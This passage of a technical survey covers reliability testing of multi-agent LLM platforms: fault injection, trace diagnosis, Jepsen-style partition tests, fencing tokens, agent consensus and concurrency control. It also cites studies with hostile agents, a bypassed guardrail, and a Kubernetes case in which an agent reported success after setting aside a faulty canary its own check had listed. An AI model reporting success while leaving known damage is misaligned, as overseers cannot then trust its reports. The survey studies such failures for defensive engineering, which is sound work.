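Only MapCoder, the weakest, has the same rank with every model. EvoMAC loses the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but comes third out of four with each of the other models. MAD is third with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and first with GPT-5.2 and Seed-1.8. But MapCoder loses at least 24 points more than the next system on every model, while the other three are always within six points of each other. This agrees with MAS-FIRE's result for MetaGPT, which also passes work from one agent to the next in sequence. Each study tested only one such pipeline, so it is too early to say that all pipelines are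 this fragile.

According to IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* code release, the team rebuilt all the systems on a single framework with the same tool interfaces. This makes the comparison between architectures fairer, but the original versions may handle errors differently.

The fifth system, a single agent called Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points on a harder programming benchmark, but that doesn't necessarily make it robust. A drop in percentage points can't exceed the clean score, so a system that solves few tasks can only drop by a few points. A system that falls from 90% to 45% loses 45 points and one that falls from 20% to 10% loses 10, although each has lost half its successes. The robustness score avoids this problem because it divides by the number of clean successes.

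Developers can already use similar methods without building their own injector. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* describes a plug-in that injects faults into tool calls and model output and requires no changes to the agent's code.

### Finding the cause in a trace

A failure that follows an injected fault may have another cause. The final answer rarely shows what caused the failure, so the tester needs a trace, a structured record of the whole run. A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call or a message, and records when the operation started, how long it took and which larger step it belongs to.

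*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that combines tracing with fault injection and uses the same boundaries for both. If a rule delays a message from a planning agent to a coding agent, the message keeps its usual place in the trace, and its span gains labels that name the fault and the rule. A tester can then compare the clean and faulty traces and look for the point where they diverge.

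Seyedghorban and colleagues tested a one-second delay on 30 programming tasks, running each task five times per condition. They measured amplification, the extra running time divided by the injected delay. In a simple two-agent system, mean amplification was 1.05 when they delayed a model call and 1.30 when they delayed a message. In ChatDev, a larger system that simulates a software company, the means were 48.1 and 59.2.

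They interpret the ChatDev figures as a small delay cascading through many later steps. But the medians are much lower, at 13.9 for the model call and 6.6 for the message, so a few very long runs must account for much of the average. A delay also doesn't change what the agents read. ChatDev's running time may simply vary by a minute or so from run to run, and dividing that by a one-second delay gives a large ratio. Comparing clean runs with each other would show whether this is the explanation.

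A trace helps only if it preserves the original cause of a failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system whose evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The real cause was that daytime jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider. The provider's response contained this information, but one layer of software wrapped it in a general error, the next never read the details, and the last kept only the error code. In such systems, another language model may read the error message next and can invent an explanation for it.

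The evidence may also be in the trace but go unused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using AI tools to annotate them. Faults tended to enter early, often before the step that human annotators had labelled decisive. Most runs already contained evidence that could have stopped them. Agents detected a problem in a third of the runs, but their response never removed the error.

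Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, measured how well language models can diagnose a fault from a trace. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench (unrelated to AgentChaos), contains 275 traces from five multi-agent applications. Each application ran each of five inputs once with each of ten kinds of fault and once without any. Zhang and colleagues checked that each fault had left its expected sign in the trace, removed the injector's labels, and asked five models to name the fault and the component responsible.

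The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It picked the right component in 31% of cases and got both the fault and the component right in 22%. The right fault was among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 cases where a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 2 of 25 where an agent called the same tool over and over.

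The traces may still have contained the information. A short program could find three identical calls in a row, but Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors to future work. They also didn't test any models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The AgentChaos team reports a similar difficulty with different faults. Existing methods identified the type of fault less than 53% of the time, and they recognised truncation, the most harmful type, in only 4.3% of cases.

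Adding the matching clean trace helped with some faults. With it, Qwen3-14B, one of the smaller models, had the right fault among its top three guesses 55 percentage points more often for overlong tool responses and 35 points more often for slow tools. The clean trace shows a normal length or duration for comparison.

Comparison with a clean trace did not help when the injector had bypassed a guardrail, a check that should block forbidden requests, because both traces record that the guardrail approved the request. To find this fault, the tester needs an oracle that applies the policy to the request independently, just as testing the refund platform requires the payment provider's own count of refunds.

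## Partition tests: cutting agents off from one another

A partition cuts every channel between two groups of agents at once. This is harsher than dropping or changing a single message, which leaves other channels open where an agent may still learn what it missed. During a partition, neither group can tell whether the other has crashed, is slow or is still working. If both carry on with the same job, they may do it twice.

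Database engineers have tested for this problem since 2013 with Jepsen, a project that maintains an open-source testing library and publishes analyses of databases, message queues and similar systems.

### How a Jepsen test works

Jepsen runs the real software on a cluster of real machines and doesn't need to see its source code. A test goes like this:

1. Several client programs send operations to the system at the same time. The test picks the operations at random, for example reads, writes and requests for a lock.
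2. Meanwhile, another process causes faults. It cuts the network between groups of machines, crashes some of them, freezes a program for a few seconds, or changes a clock.
3. The test records a history, which lists when each operation started, when it ended and what result the client received.
4. After the run, a checker compares the history with a model, a short description of how a correct system responds to one operation at a time.

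Pauses matter as much as partitions, because a frozen program resumes whatever it was about to do without detecting that time has passed. An agent waiting for its model to finish a long response is in a similar position.

The clients' operations overlap, so the checker needs a rule for comparing them with a model that handles one at a time. The strictest common rule is linearizability. Jepsen defines it as the requirement that every operation appears to happen all at once, in some order that agrees with real time. An operation can't take effect before the client sends it or after the client hears that it is complete. As *Strong consistency models* explains, it must therefore take effect at some moment in between. A history is linearizable if at least one order of its operations meets two conditions:

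- If one operation ended before another began, it comes first in the order.
- A correct system that executed the operations one by one in this order would return exactly the recorded results.

Suppose payment agent A writes "refunded" in the order record between seconds 2 and 4, and agent B reads the record between seconds 3 and 5. B may see either the old or the new entry, because the two operations overlap. If B starts reading at second 6, the only correct result is "refunded".

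A call that timed out is harder to place in the order because the checker has to allow for every possible outcome, including that it took effect late. The checker can report a violation only after ruling out every order, since one legal order is enough for a history to pass.

According to Jepsen, some or all machines in a linearizable system must stop making progress during a partition. The tester should therefore expect some refunds to wait. A payment agent that can't reach the lock service is behaving correctly if it declines to pay, provided the customer gets the money within a set time after the connection returns.

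### Two holders of one lock

Jepsen's *etcd 3.4.3* (2020) tested etcd, a small database that other systems, including the cluster manager Kubernetes, use for coordination. The report found no fault in how etcd stored and returned values, even with partitions, crashes and pauses, but it found that etcd's locks were unsafe.

etcd ties each lock to a lease, which expires after a set time unless the holder keeps renewing it. Without an expiry time, a crashed holder would block everyone else forever. The trouble is that a silent holder may only be slow or unreachable, in which case two clients end up believing that they hold the lock.

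Jepsen measured how many updates were lost when five processes used a lock to protect a set of numbers. Each process read the set, waited about a second and wrote it back with one number added. With two-second leases and a pause every five seconds, about 18% of the confirmed updates disappeared. Two clients sometimes held the same lock at the same time even when the test caused no faults.

A bug made this worse by letting the server give the lock to a waiting client whose own lease had already expired. The etcd developers fixed the bug, but no change to the lock service alone can remove the problem completely. In their reply, they accepted that a disconnected or paused holder might use the protected resource at the same time as the new holder.

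### A double refund during a partition

Suppose the refund shop uses this kind of lock to stop A and B from both paying the same order. An agent must hold an order's lock before paying it. The lease lasts 30 seconds, and a background program renews it every 10 seconds while the agent's model is working, so the agent doesn't lose the lock just because its model is slow.

The test then cuts A off from the lock service and the order record. The payment provider is an outside company that both agents can still reach. The history looks like this:

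| Second | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A requests the lock for order 1001 | Granted, with number 7 |
| 1–2 | A reads the order record | No refund |
| 10 | A's background program renews the lease | Lease now ends at second 40 |
| 12 | The test cuts A off | |
| 40 | A's lease expires | |
| 41–42 | B requests the lock | Granted, with number 8 |
| 42–43 | B reads the order record | No refund |
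| 50–51 | B calls the refund tool | Paid |
| 52–53 | B writes "refunded" in the record | Confirmed |
| 60–61 | A's model has finished its response, and A calls the refund tool | Paid |
| 62 | A tries to write "refunded" in the record | No answer |

In the model of a correct refund service, the first call for an order returns "paid", and every later call returns "already refunded" and pays nothing. B's call ended at second 51 and A's began at second 60, so any legal sequence must put B first. A should then have received "already refunded", but it received "paid", so no legal sequence exists. Ignoring the times wouldn't help, because if A went first, B should have received "already refunded" instead of "paid".

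The tester has to base the model on what the shop needs. A model copied from the refund tool, which issues a refund every time it accepts a call, would let this history pass.

The lock service worked as intended, since it recognised only one holder at a time. Kleppmann (2016) explains in *How to do distributed locking* that reading and then writing under an expiring lock is unsafe "even if you have a perfect lock service". Checking the lease just before the payment doesn't solve the problem, because the program may pause between the check and the payment, or the network may delay the payment request. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets by about 90 seconds.

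The gap between check and payment is probably wider with agents. If the check and the payment are separate tool calls, the model has to generate text between them, which can take several seconds.

A longer lease would make the double refund rarer, but B would wait longer whenever A really had crashed. The right length is hard to choose. *Token Coherence* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to share documents, describes valid changes that the system reversed because the lease ran out before the model finished generating. A formula for the lease length would require a statistical model of how long language models take to respond, which *Token Coherence* doesn't have.

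*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a lease determines when the platform may give work to another worker, but doesn't establish that the previous worker has stopped. DBOS, a vendor of software that resumes interrupted workflows, warns on its *Concurrent Executions* documentation page about "zombie" executors that are still running a workflow after another machine has taken it over.

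### Fencing tokens

The usual remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time the lock service grants the lock. In the history above, A's token is 7 and B's is 8. Each agent's software attaches the token to every call to the refund tool. The tool stores the highest token it has received for each order and rejects any call with a lower one.

At second 50, B's call arrives with token 8, and the tool makes the payment and stores the 8. At second 60, A's call arrives with token 7, and the tool rejects it because 7 is less than 8. The history contains one payment followed by one rejection, which is a legal order.

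This rule doesn't prevent every duplicate refund. Suppose A's model finishes earlier, so A's call arrives at second 45. B already holds the lock and has read the record, but it hasn't called the refund tool. The tool hasn't received token 8 yet, so it accepts A's call. At second 50 it accepts B's call as well, because 8 is higher than 7, and the customer gets two refunds.

The shop can close the gap by having B query the refund tool with token 8 to check whether the order has been refunded. If A has already paid, B stops. If not, the tool has stored token 8 and will reject A's later call. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses a related rule in which a gateway in front of the tool refuses any new action under the old number once it has received the new one. The paper also places the critical check at the last trusted point before the action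 takes effect. A check in the order database would not have stopped A, because A can pay without reaching the database.

Giving both agents the same idempotency key, such as "refund-1001", would also prevent the second payment if the provider recognises the key. Fencing tokens cover more cases because they can block late actions that aren't duplicates, such as A coming back and overwriting a delivery address that B has since corrected. If an outside provider supports neither method, the shop can send all calls through its own gateway, although a request the gateway has already forwarded may still arrive late.

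The test should vary when the partition starts and how long it lasts. The simple token rule passes whenever B pays before A, so a tester who always starts the partition at second 12 and always gets a slow response from A would never find the second refund. The test should also continue after the connection returns, because delayed requests arrive then.

### The search for a full test on agents

No published test appears to apply the whole Jepsen method to a platform with live language-model agents. The closest is an analysis of Orkes Conductor, software that runs multi-step workflows and restarts them after crashes. In September 2026, Orkes announced that agents could run on the same engine as ordinary workflows, and in October it published a post about Jepsen's results.

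Jepsen found three serious errors in the workflow engine Conductor. It could abandon a workflow it had confirmed, lose it, or mark it as completed without ever executing it. Orkes has fixed these three errors. Conductor also ran simultaneous copies of the same task more often than expected. Agents running on Conductor would have been exposed to all of these problems, but the findings don't cover how agents behave when the engine fails.

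Some tests called "Jepsen-style" are much weaker. *FluctlightDB* (2026) describes such tests for a database that stores an agent's memories. The tests kill the program mid-write and damage its log. They pass if the database then opens correctly and at least one memory is recoverable, so a database could lose all but one memory and still pass.

Adapting the full method would take some thought, because agents don't fit neatly into its two roles. In a database test, the clients are simple programs that belong to the test, and the database is the system under test. Agents act as clients when they call tools, but they are also part of the system under test. The tester could generate random customer requests and record the tool calls the agents make.

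Building the test shouldn't be the main obstacle. Jepsen typically spends two to four days on the basic set-up, one to five days on a first set of operations and about a week on basic faults. Running the test costs more with agents, because every decision needs a model call. One compromise would be to run thousands of partitions with scripted stand-ins for the agents, to test the lock, the record and the refund tool, and then run a smaller number with real models. Even then, the checker could judge only operations with definite results, not whether an agent replied correctly to a colleague's message.

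### What lost and damaged messages do to agents

The evidence on live agents comes mostly from experiments that interfere with single messages. In the largest, Zhou and colleagues carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, which included shopping on simulated websites, repairing software and office work. They used three workflows:

- In Sequential, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence passes through a verifier to an agent that makes the final decision.
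- Flat has the same path, but the worker's evidence also goes directly to the deciding agent.
- In Hierarchical, a supervisor instructs the worker, then receives and checks the evidence itself.

In the main experiment, the injector either withheld the request to the worker or interfered with the worker's evidence by withholding it, delaying it past a deadline, removing part of it, corrupting it or replacing it with an old version. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models.

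Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in task failure. Flat succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. On a matched set of runs, switching to Flat turned 19–27% of the failures into successes, while switching to a different model did so for at most 4.5%.

The overall failure rate depends heavily on the choice of workflows. It would have been 47% with Flat alone and about 97% with only the other two.

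Flat did better because its second path carried a copy of the evidence that the injector had not touched. When the evidence disappeared from the main path, Flat's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of either other workflow. When the fault struck before the two paths divided, the difference was less than one point. In a smaller follow-up experiment, Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence on every path, and Flat failed in all 18 runs. A partition that isolated the worker would cut off both copies at once, so Flat would lose its advantage.

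Sequential and Hierarchical had very low success rates partly because they had no way to resend a message. This is clearest in the website administration tasks. When the injector dropped a tool's result, the worker was often still browsing and could look again. Of 110 such runs with DeepSeek, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of these succeeded. The 28 that did not receive one all failed. When the injector dropped the finished evidence, the worker had already stopped, no agent called a tool again, and every run failed.

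In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues added resending and a filter for duplicates. Success rose from 0% to 100% for both lost and duplicated messages. A platform with ordinary retries should therefore handle lost messages far better than the main results suggest, as long as the connection comes back.

Retries don't help when a message arrives damaged and nobody notices. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. The share of silent failures was 76.2% when part of the evidence was missing and 26.3% when the evidence was corrupted. It was zero when the evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, because that left an obvious gap in the workflow.

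The 76.2% is partly a result of the scoring. For some tasks, a run counted as successful only if the expected evidence supported the final result, so a run with the right answer could still fail. Zhou and colleagues show a run in which three pieces of evidence disappeared, the verifier accepted the message anyway, and the final answer was correct, but the run counted as a silent failure. On the software repair tasks, Flat failed in 100% of runs when the injector removed part of the evidence but in only 3.1% when it corrupted the evidence, which suggests that the score didn't measure only the quality of the repair.

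A shop may want this strict rule for refunds, since an auditor can't check a payment with no supporting evidence. But a run that gives a wrong answer needs a different fix from one that gives the right answer without evidence, so a tester should count the two separately.

Stronger models may not notice damaged content either. *Airlock* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar, and the injector altered a booking. The six set-ups included ones with GPT 6.1 sol, Gemini 4 and Opus 5.5. In every run with a fault, the agent that read the false booking adopted it. However, more than half of the 161 runs used a single open model, so each of the others had few runs. A well-formed calendar entry also gives an agent little reason to doubt it, however capable the model.

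The message-routing faults that Jia and colleagues injected did little harm to MetaGPT, but these faults left the content of the messages intact. Zhou and colleagues used an injector that removed or changed information the next agent needed.

Zhou and colleagues also injected faults into the network itself, including temporary partitions, in 3,600 runs. A partition, lost packets or an irregular delay could each appear to an agent as a timeout. An agent that gets a timeout therefore can't reliably tell whether it has been cut off, and it shouldn't be the one to decide whether it still owns an order.

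### Agreement among agents

Conventional platforms leave that decision to a consensus protocol, a procedure by which machines agree on one value even if some of them fail. Two experiments suggest that letting agents settle it by talking to each other would be unreliable, even on a network that delivers every message.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on a number. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, the agents sent each other a proposed number with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if they all held the same number and it was one of the starting numbers.

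Only 41.6% of 600 games without hostile agents ended in success. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Mentioning in the prompt that hostile agents might exist reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones, and the success rate fell further. Most failed games ran out of time, which breaks a liveness property. Agents rarely broke a safety property by agreeing on an invalid result. For a refund shop, this would mean more customers waiting for their money than getting it twice.

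The task is easy for a conventional program. If every agent adopted the lowest number it had seen, a group without hostile agents would agree after one exchange of messages. The agents had no such rule and had to find a common number through discussion.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a rule from classical theory would help. On a reliable network where every agent can reach every other, a procedure that guarantees agreement exists if and only if fewer than a third of the agents are Byzantine. With B Byzantine agents among N, that means

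N ≥ 3B + 1.

Anand and Pappas used 15 honest agents, so N = 15 + B, and the condition holds for up to seven hostile agents. The agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and again had to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Without help, they often failed even with well below seven hostile agents. These failures are consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a suitable procedure exists, not that agents will follow one.

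The researchers then put a filter in front of each honest agent. It sorts the numbers the agent receives and removes the B lowest and B highest. With one hostile agent, for example, the numbers 3, 20, 21, 22 and 49 become 20, 21 and 22. In one set of games, with ten per condition, the filter raised the success rate from 10% to 100% with two hostile agents and from 30% to 100% with four. The filter added little in a network where agents could reach only some of the others, because the agents there already agreed most of the time when the number of hostile agents was within the theoretical limit.

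The filter suited this attack because the hostile agents had instructions to push towards the ends of the range. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who proposed numbers in the middle could get past it. Even with no hostile agents, setting the filter to remove six numbers from each end raised success from 60% to 100%. That leaves each agent with three similar values out of 15, so most of the agreement probably came from the filter and not from the agents' reasoning. The filter also needs proposals that can be sorted, so it works for numbers but not for plans or explanations.

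Both experiments used small models, and current ones may do better. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups of 36 agents running open models agreed in only 165 of 2,160 games, but those agents had conflicting incentives, which makes agreement harder. Agents running the newer ChatGPT 5.6-sol took longer to agree when the network had tight clusters and they could communicate only locally. When agents in such a network could not communicate at all, they never agreed.

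The refund platform would be safer if a conventional consensus service decided who holds the lock, as Kleppmann recommends, and the refund tool checked the token. Where agents must agree among themselves, a tester could add a partition to the number game. Splitting eight agents into groups of six and two would be a demanding test, because six votes are enough to end the game while the other two agents still hold different numbers.

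## Concurrent changes to shared state

The double refund in the partition test required a broken connection, but agents can also corrupt a shared record when the network and every tool work properly.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had put a bad software image on three services, including one named geo. Agent A was assigned to find and repair every affected service. Agent B was assigned to prepare a canary for geo, which is a copy of the service that would later take a small share of real traffic.

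| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 4.5 | A lists the services and finds three with the bad image |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found the canary in its search and repaired it. No alarm went off because the canary wasn't taking traffic yet.

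Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently, because every read was correct at the time. This may excuse A too much, because A's closing check listed the new canary and A decided it was outside the task.

### Read, generate, write

Khan divides an agent's work on a shared record into three phases. The agent reads some values, its model generates a response, and the platform writes the result. The values in the agent's context don't update when the record changes, so the agent misses later changes unless it rereads the record or something notifies it.

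A database transaction also reads and then writes, but usually within milliseconds. Generation takes seconds or minutes, which gives other agents much more time to interfere. Suppose they change a record once a minute on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one change during a gap of w seconds is

1 − e^(−w/60).

This is about 0.008% for a gap of 5 milliseconds, 28% for 20 seconds and 86% for two minutes. Faster models would therefore reduce conflicts, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems.

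### Serializability, lost updates and stale generation

A run is serializable if it is equivalent to running the same agents one at a time, in some order. Lyu and colleagues require a match both in what each agent read and in the final state. Serializability applies to whole tasks made of several operations and allows any order, while linearizability, the rule in the partition tests, applies to single operations and requires an order consistent with real time. The canary run isn't serializable, because neither order leaves the bad image on the canary.

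A lost update occurs when one agent's write erases another's because both started from the same old value. Suppose the refund shop keeps a running total of the day's refunds, and the two payment agents update it after refunds of €40 and €25:

| Second | Event | Total in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A reads the total | €500 |
| 1 | B reads the total | €500 |
| 6 | A adds €40 and writes the result | €540 |
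| 9 | B adds €25 to the €500 it read and writes the result | €525 |

Either serial order would give €565, so this run isn't serializable.

Stale generation occurs when an agent finishes its work on the basis of a value that another agent has since changed:

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A reads that the approved refund for order 1001 is €40 |
| 3 | The intake agent raises it to €60, because the customer reported a second broken item |
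| 8 | A pays €40 and writes "refunded" |

In Khan's definition, operation i reads a record at time r(i) and commits its own writes at time w(i). Another agent's operation j writes to the record that i read, at time w(j). The run contains stale generation if

r(i) < w(j) < w(i)

and the value that j wrote differs from the value that i read. Here 0 < 3 < 8, and €60 differs from €40.

Stale generation doesn't always break serializability. If the intake agent never reads the payment status, the run above is equivalent to one in which A pays €40 and the intake agent raises the amount afterwards. The run would pass a test that only checks for an equivalent serial order, even though the shop still owes the customer €20. To catch the error, the tester needs an invariant specific to the shop, such as "each payment equals the approved amount at the time of payment".

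### Detectors with machine-checked proofs

Khan's catalogue contains four more anomalies besides stale generation:

- Phantom tool: an agent plans to use a tool, and the platform removes the tool before the agent calls it.
- Causal cascade: the platform reverses one agent's change but keeps work that another agent based on it.
- Tool-effect reordering: an agent issues several actions in one order, and they take effect in another.
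- Split view: two agents read different values of the same record from different copies of it.

Khan wrote detectors for all of these anomalies except split view. Each detector searches a log of operations for one anomaly. Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, confirmed that the detectors match their formal specifications. For stale generation, this means the detector raises an alarm exactly when the log meets the definition. But the detector for causal cascades can raise false alarms, because an ordinary log doesn't show which operations the platform reversed.

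The proofs rule out a large class of bugs in the detectors, but they can't show that an anomaly did any harm. Khan's framework assumes deterministic generation, in which a model always gives the same output for the same input. Khan explains that the proofs about logs hold without this assumption. The assumption matters when interpreting an alarm, because a real agent might have written the same thing after reading the new value.

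Khan tested this by giving agents the new value in place of the old one and checking whether their decisions changed. In a controlled task that assigned priorities to support tickets, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In logs from earlier sessions, the result depended on the agent's job. A reviewer that had read a document too early changed its verdict in all 43 cases, while an editor that wrote its own text regardless of the value changed its decision in none of 100. Counting alarms can therefore greatly overstate the damage.

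### How often the anomalies occur

Khan ran 100 sessions on each of three workloads with GPT-4o, and stale generation appeared at very different rates:

| Workload | Design | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-execute | A planner writes a plan, then an executor reads it | 1% |
| Triage | Three agents handle a ticket, with overlapping reads | 35% |
| Edit-review | Two agents read a document before either changes it | 100% |

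These rates say little about real platforms, because Khan built the workloads to suppress or produce the effect. Edit-review guarantees it.

Six more scenarios followed public examples for agent frameworks. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of the one scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. Khan also ran the detector on logs from the MAST collection, where agents rarely compete for shared records, and found no stale generation in 600 traces. Khan's software couldn't parse the formats of another 642 traces.

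Lost updates are easier to find in real software. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, users could see a to-do list while the agents worked, but it vanished when the run ended because a later step had overwritten it with an empty value. The underlying framework, LangGraph, keeps only the last value by default. Khan reproduced the loss without a language model. Two items disappeared under the default rule but survived when a function merged the old and new values. The developers' fix then clashed with another component that defined the same list differently. This is a lost update only in a broad sense, since the bug can occur without two agents racing.

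Letta, a platform that gives agents long-term memory, provides a clearer example. In each of six rounds, Khan had four agents add their next step to one shared block of text at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared, the number expected if only the last write in each round survived. Letta's documentation warns of this and advises giving each agent its own section.

### What prevention costs

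Databases have two standard ways to prevent such conflicts. With locking, an agent locks the records it needs before reading them and keeps them locked until it has written its result. With snapshot isolation, agents read without locks, and the platform checks for conflicting changes when an agent tries to write. Khan recommends a strict version that rejects the write if anything the agent read has changed.

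Locking multiplied the cost of a triage session by 1.6 with GPT-4o and by up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had no clear effect on cost in the other two workloads. Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens on plan-execute, the only workload where Khan could measure an increase.

These costs look low partly because of how the test runtimes handled conflicts. In edit-review, both methods dropped the reviewer's change in every session, so some of the saving probably came from work that never reached the record. Khan counted the repeated work in a separate experiment with heavier conflict. Token use rose by about 108% times the share of attempts the platform rejected, or roughly one extra generation per rejection. At a 50% rejection rate, token use would rise by about 54%.

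### S-Bus: checking what each agent has read

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that sits between agents and their shared records. It logs which version of each record an agent has read. When the agent tries to write, the server compares those versions with the current ones. If any has changed, it rejects the write, and the agent has to read again and regenerate its answer.

Khan reports that without such protection, four agents writing to one record silently overwrote each other's work in 20 of 20 trials. The figure appears in a single sentence, and the section cited for it describes a different case, in which four agents worked on a software bug and never conflicted. The result is plausible, since simultaneous writes under a last-write-wins rule will almost always erase something, but it doesn't show how often agents on a real platform write to one record at once.

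In a better-documented experiment, four agents planned data pipelines, each writing its own record and reading the others'. With the check off, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated version of another record, compared with none of 638 when it was on. Khan didn't measure whether those 590 writes led to worse plans. In another experiment, where agents worked on separate parts of a software task, a language model judged all 600 outputs coherent, whether the check was on or off.

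Preventing every lost update does not guarantee a coherent record. When all four agents had to write to one record, the check made the results slightly worse. The judge found contradictions in all 90 trials with the check on and in 77 of 90 with it off. S-Bus preserved more of the agents' contributions, as intended, but those contributions disagreed, for example about how much of a portfolio to hold in shares.

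S-Bus also can't check reads it doesn't detect. On the main workload, only 26.1% of an agent's references to shared records at a given step matched a read the server had just logged. Remembering earlier reads closes much of this gap, though Khan puts true coverage below 70%.

### CoAgent: letting the model judge a conflict

Locks and version checks treat every overlap as a conflict, even if another agent has only added a line to a log file. Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent to let the model decide whether a change matters. It works like this:

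1. The platform ranks the agents when they start. The final result should match running them one at a time in that order.
2. All agents work at once, and their writes take effect immediately.
3. If an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has read, the platform sends the lower-ranked agent a notice with the new value.
4. That agent's model decides whether the change affects its plan, and repairs only the steps that depended on the old value.
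5. If two writes arrive in the wrong order, the platform undoes and reapplies them. Each tool must therefore come with a way to reverse its action.

An agent can't reverse a payment or an email, so the platform holds such actions until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

In the canary case, B received a notice when A repaired geo. B then changed the canary's image with one command and kept the rest of its work. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other and 63.7 seconds with a method that restarted B's whole task.

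Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict, five from simulated office work and five from cluster repair, with ten trials per method. Without coordination, the agents passed only 13% of trials. CoAgent came within about 5% of the correctness of serial runs, was 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times the tokens. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as serial runs, because the agents often deadlocked, each waiting for a record the other had locked. Restarting a task after a conflict was slower than serial runs and used 1.83 times the tokens.

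In five of the hundred CoAgent trials, an agent received the notice but wrongly decided that it didn't matter. Locking prevents this error because it doesn't depend on an agent's judgment. All the agents ran on DeepSeek v4 flash, a small model, and a stronger one might misjudge less often. For refunds, though, holding every payment until the higher-ranked agents finish would remove much of the speed advantage.

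### Is concurrency control the first thing to build?

Yang and colleagues argue that managing concurrent changes should be a central part of any platform whose agents share data that can change. They believe many failures that researchers attribute to poor communication are really conflicts over shared state. For example, one agent may announce a plan and another may correct it after a third has already started on the original version.

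Part of their evidence is weak. They trace MAST's misalignment failures to stale reads and inconsistent state, but Khan's detector found no stale generation in the MAST traces it could read. They argue more convincingly that some conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however capable the model. Even so, a platform may be able to avoid most conflicts by simpler means.

Running one agent at a time prevents all of these conflicts. It slows work less than one might expect, since uncoordinated pairs of agents in Lyu and colleagues' tests were only about 1.5 times as fast as serial ones. The refund shop could apply the rule to each order separately, so that many agents work at once but only one handles order 1001. Data shared across orders, such as the daily total, would still need protection.

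Programmers commonly give each agent its own files. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 participants divided their work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claimed whole files before editing, and the main experiment produced no semantic conflicts (edits that merge cleanly but contradict each other). The paper cites a rate of 5–10% for CodeCRDT, a system that merges simultaneous edits automatically. But separate files only prevent conflicts between writes. In the canary case, A and B never wrote to the same object, but the result was still wrong because B had read something that A was about to change.

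The third option is to give each agent a copy of the project and merge the copies afterwards. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared this with a shared workspace in which a manager told agents to avoid each other's files:

| Benchmark | One agent | Shared workspace | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

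Commit0-Lite shows the agents which files depend on each other, but PaperBench does not. This may be why agents sharing a workspace did worse than a single agent on PaperBench.

Copies have limits too. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that they keep edits apart but don't establish that the edits are compatible. Two changes can merge without a textual conflict and still break the program. The merge also needs protection, and *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a coding assistant that gives each task its own copy, uses a lock for that step. The copies aren't always fully separate, either. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a standing permission that a user grants in one copy usually applies in all of them. Some shared systems, such as a shop's payment provider, can't be copied and merged later.

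For the refund platform, one agent per order and a version check on shared totals would probably be enough. CoAgent's approach makes more sense for agents that read widely and change a live system, where nobody can divide the work in advance.

### Forcing a conflict in a test

A test suite that runs one agent at a time will never find these failures, even if it grows from 100 cases to 10,000 (tianpan.co, *The Tool That Worked Until Two Agents Called It At Once*, 2026). AWS advises developers to trigger concurrent requests, which is easy to set up but leaves the order of the steps to chance.

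A scripted scheduler lets the tester choose the order. The tester puts a gate in front of every tool call, and the gate holds the call until the script releases it. To force the lost update in the refund total, the script does the following:

1. It sets the total to €500 and gives A a refund of €40 and B a refund of €25.
2. It lets A read the total, then holds A's next call.
3. It lets B read the total, then holds B's next call.
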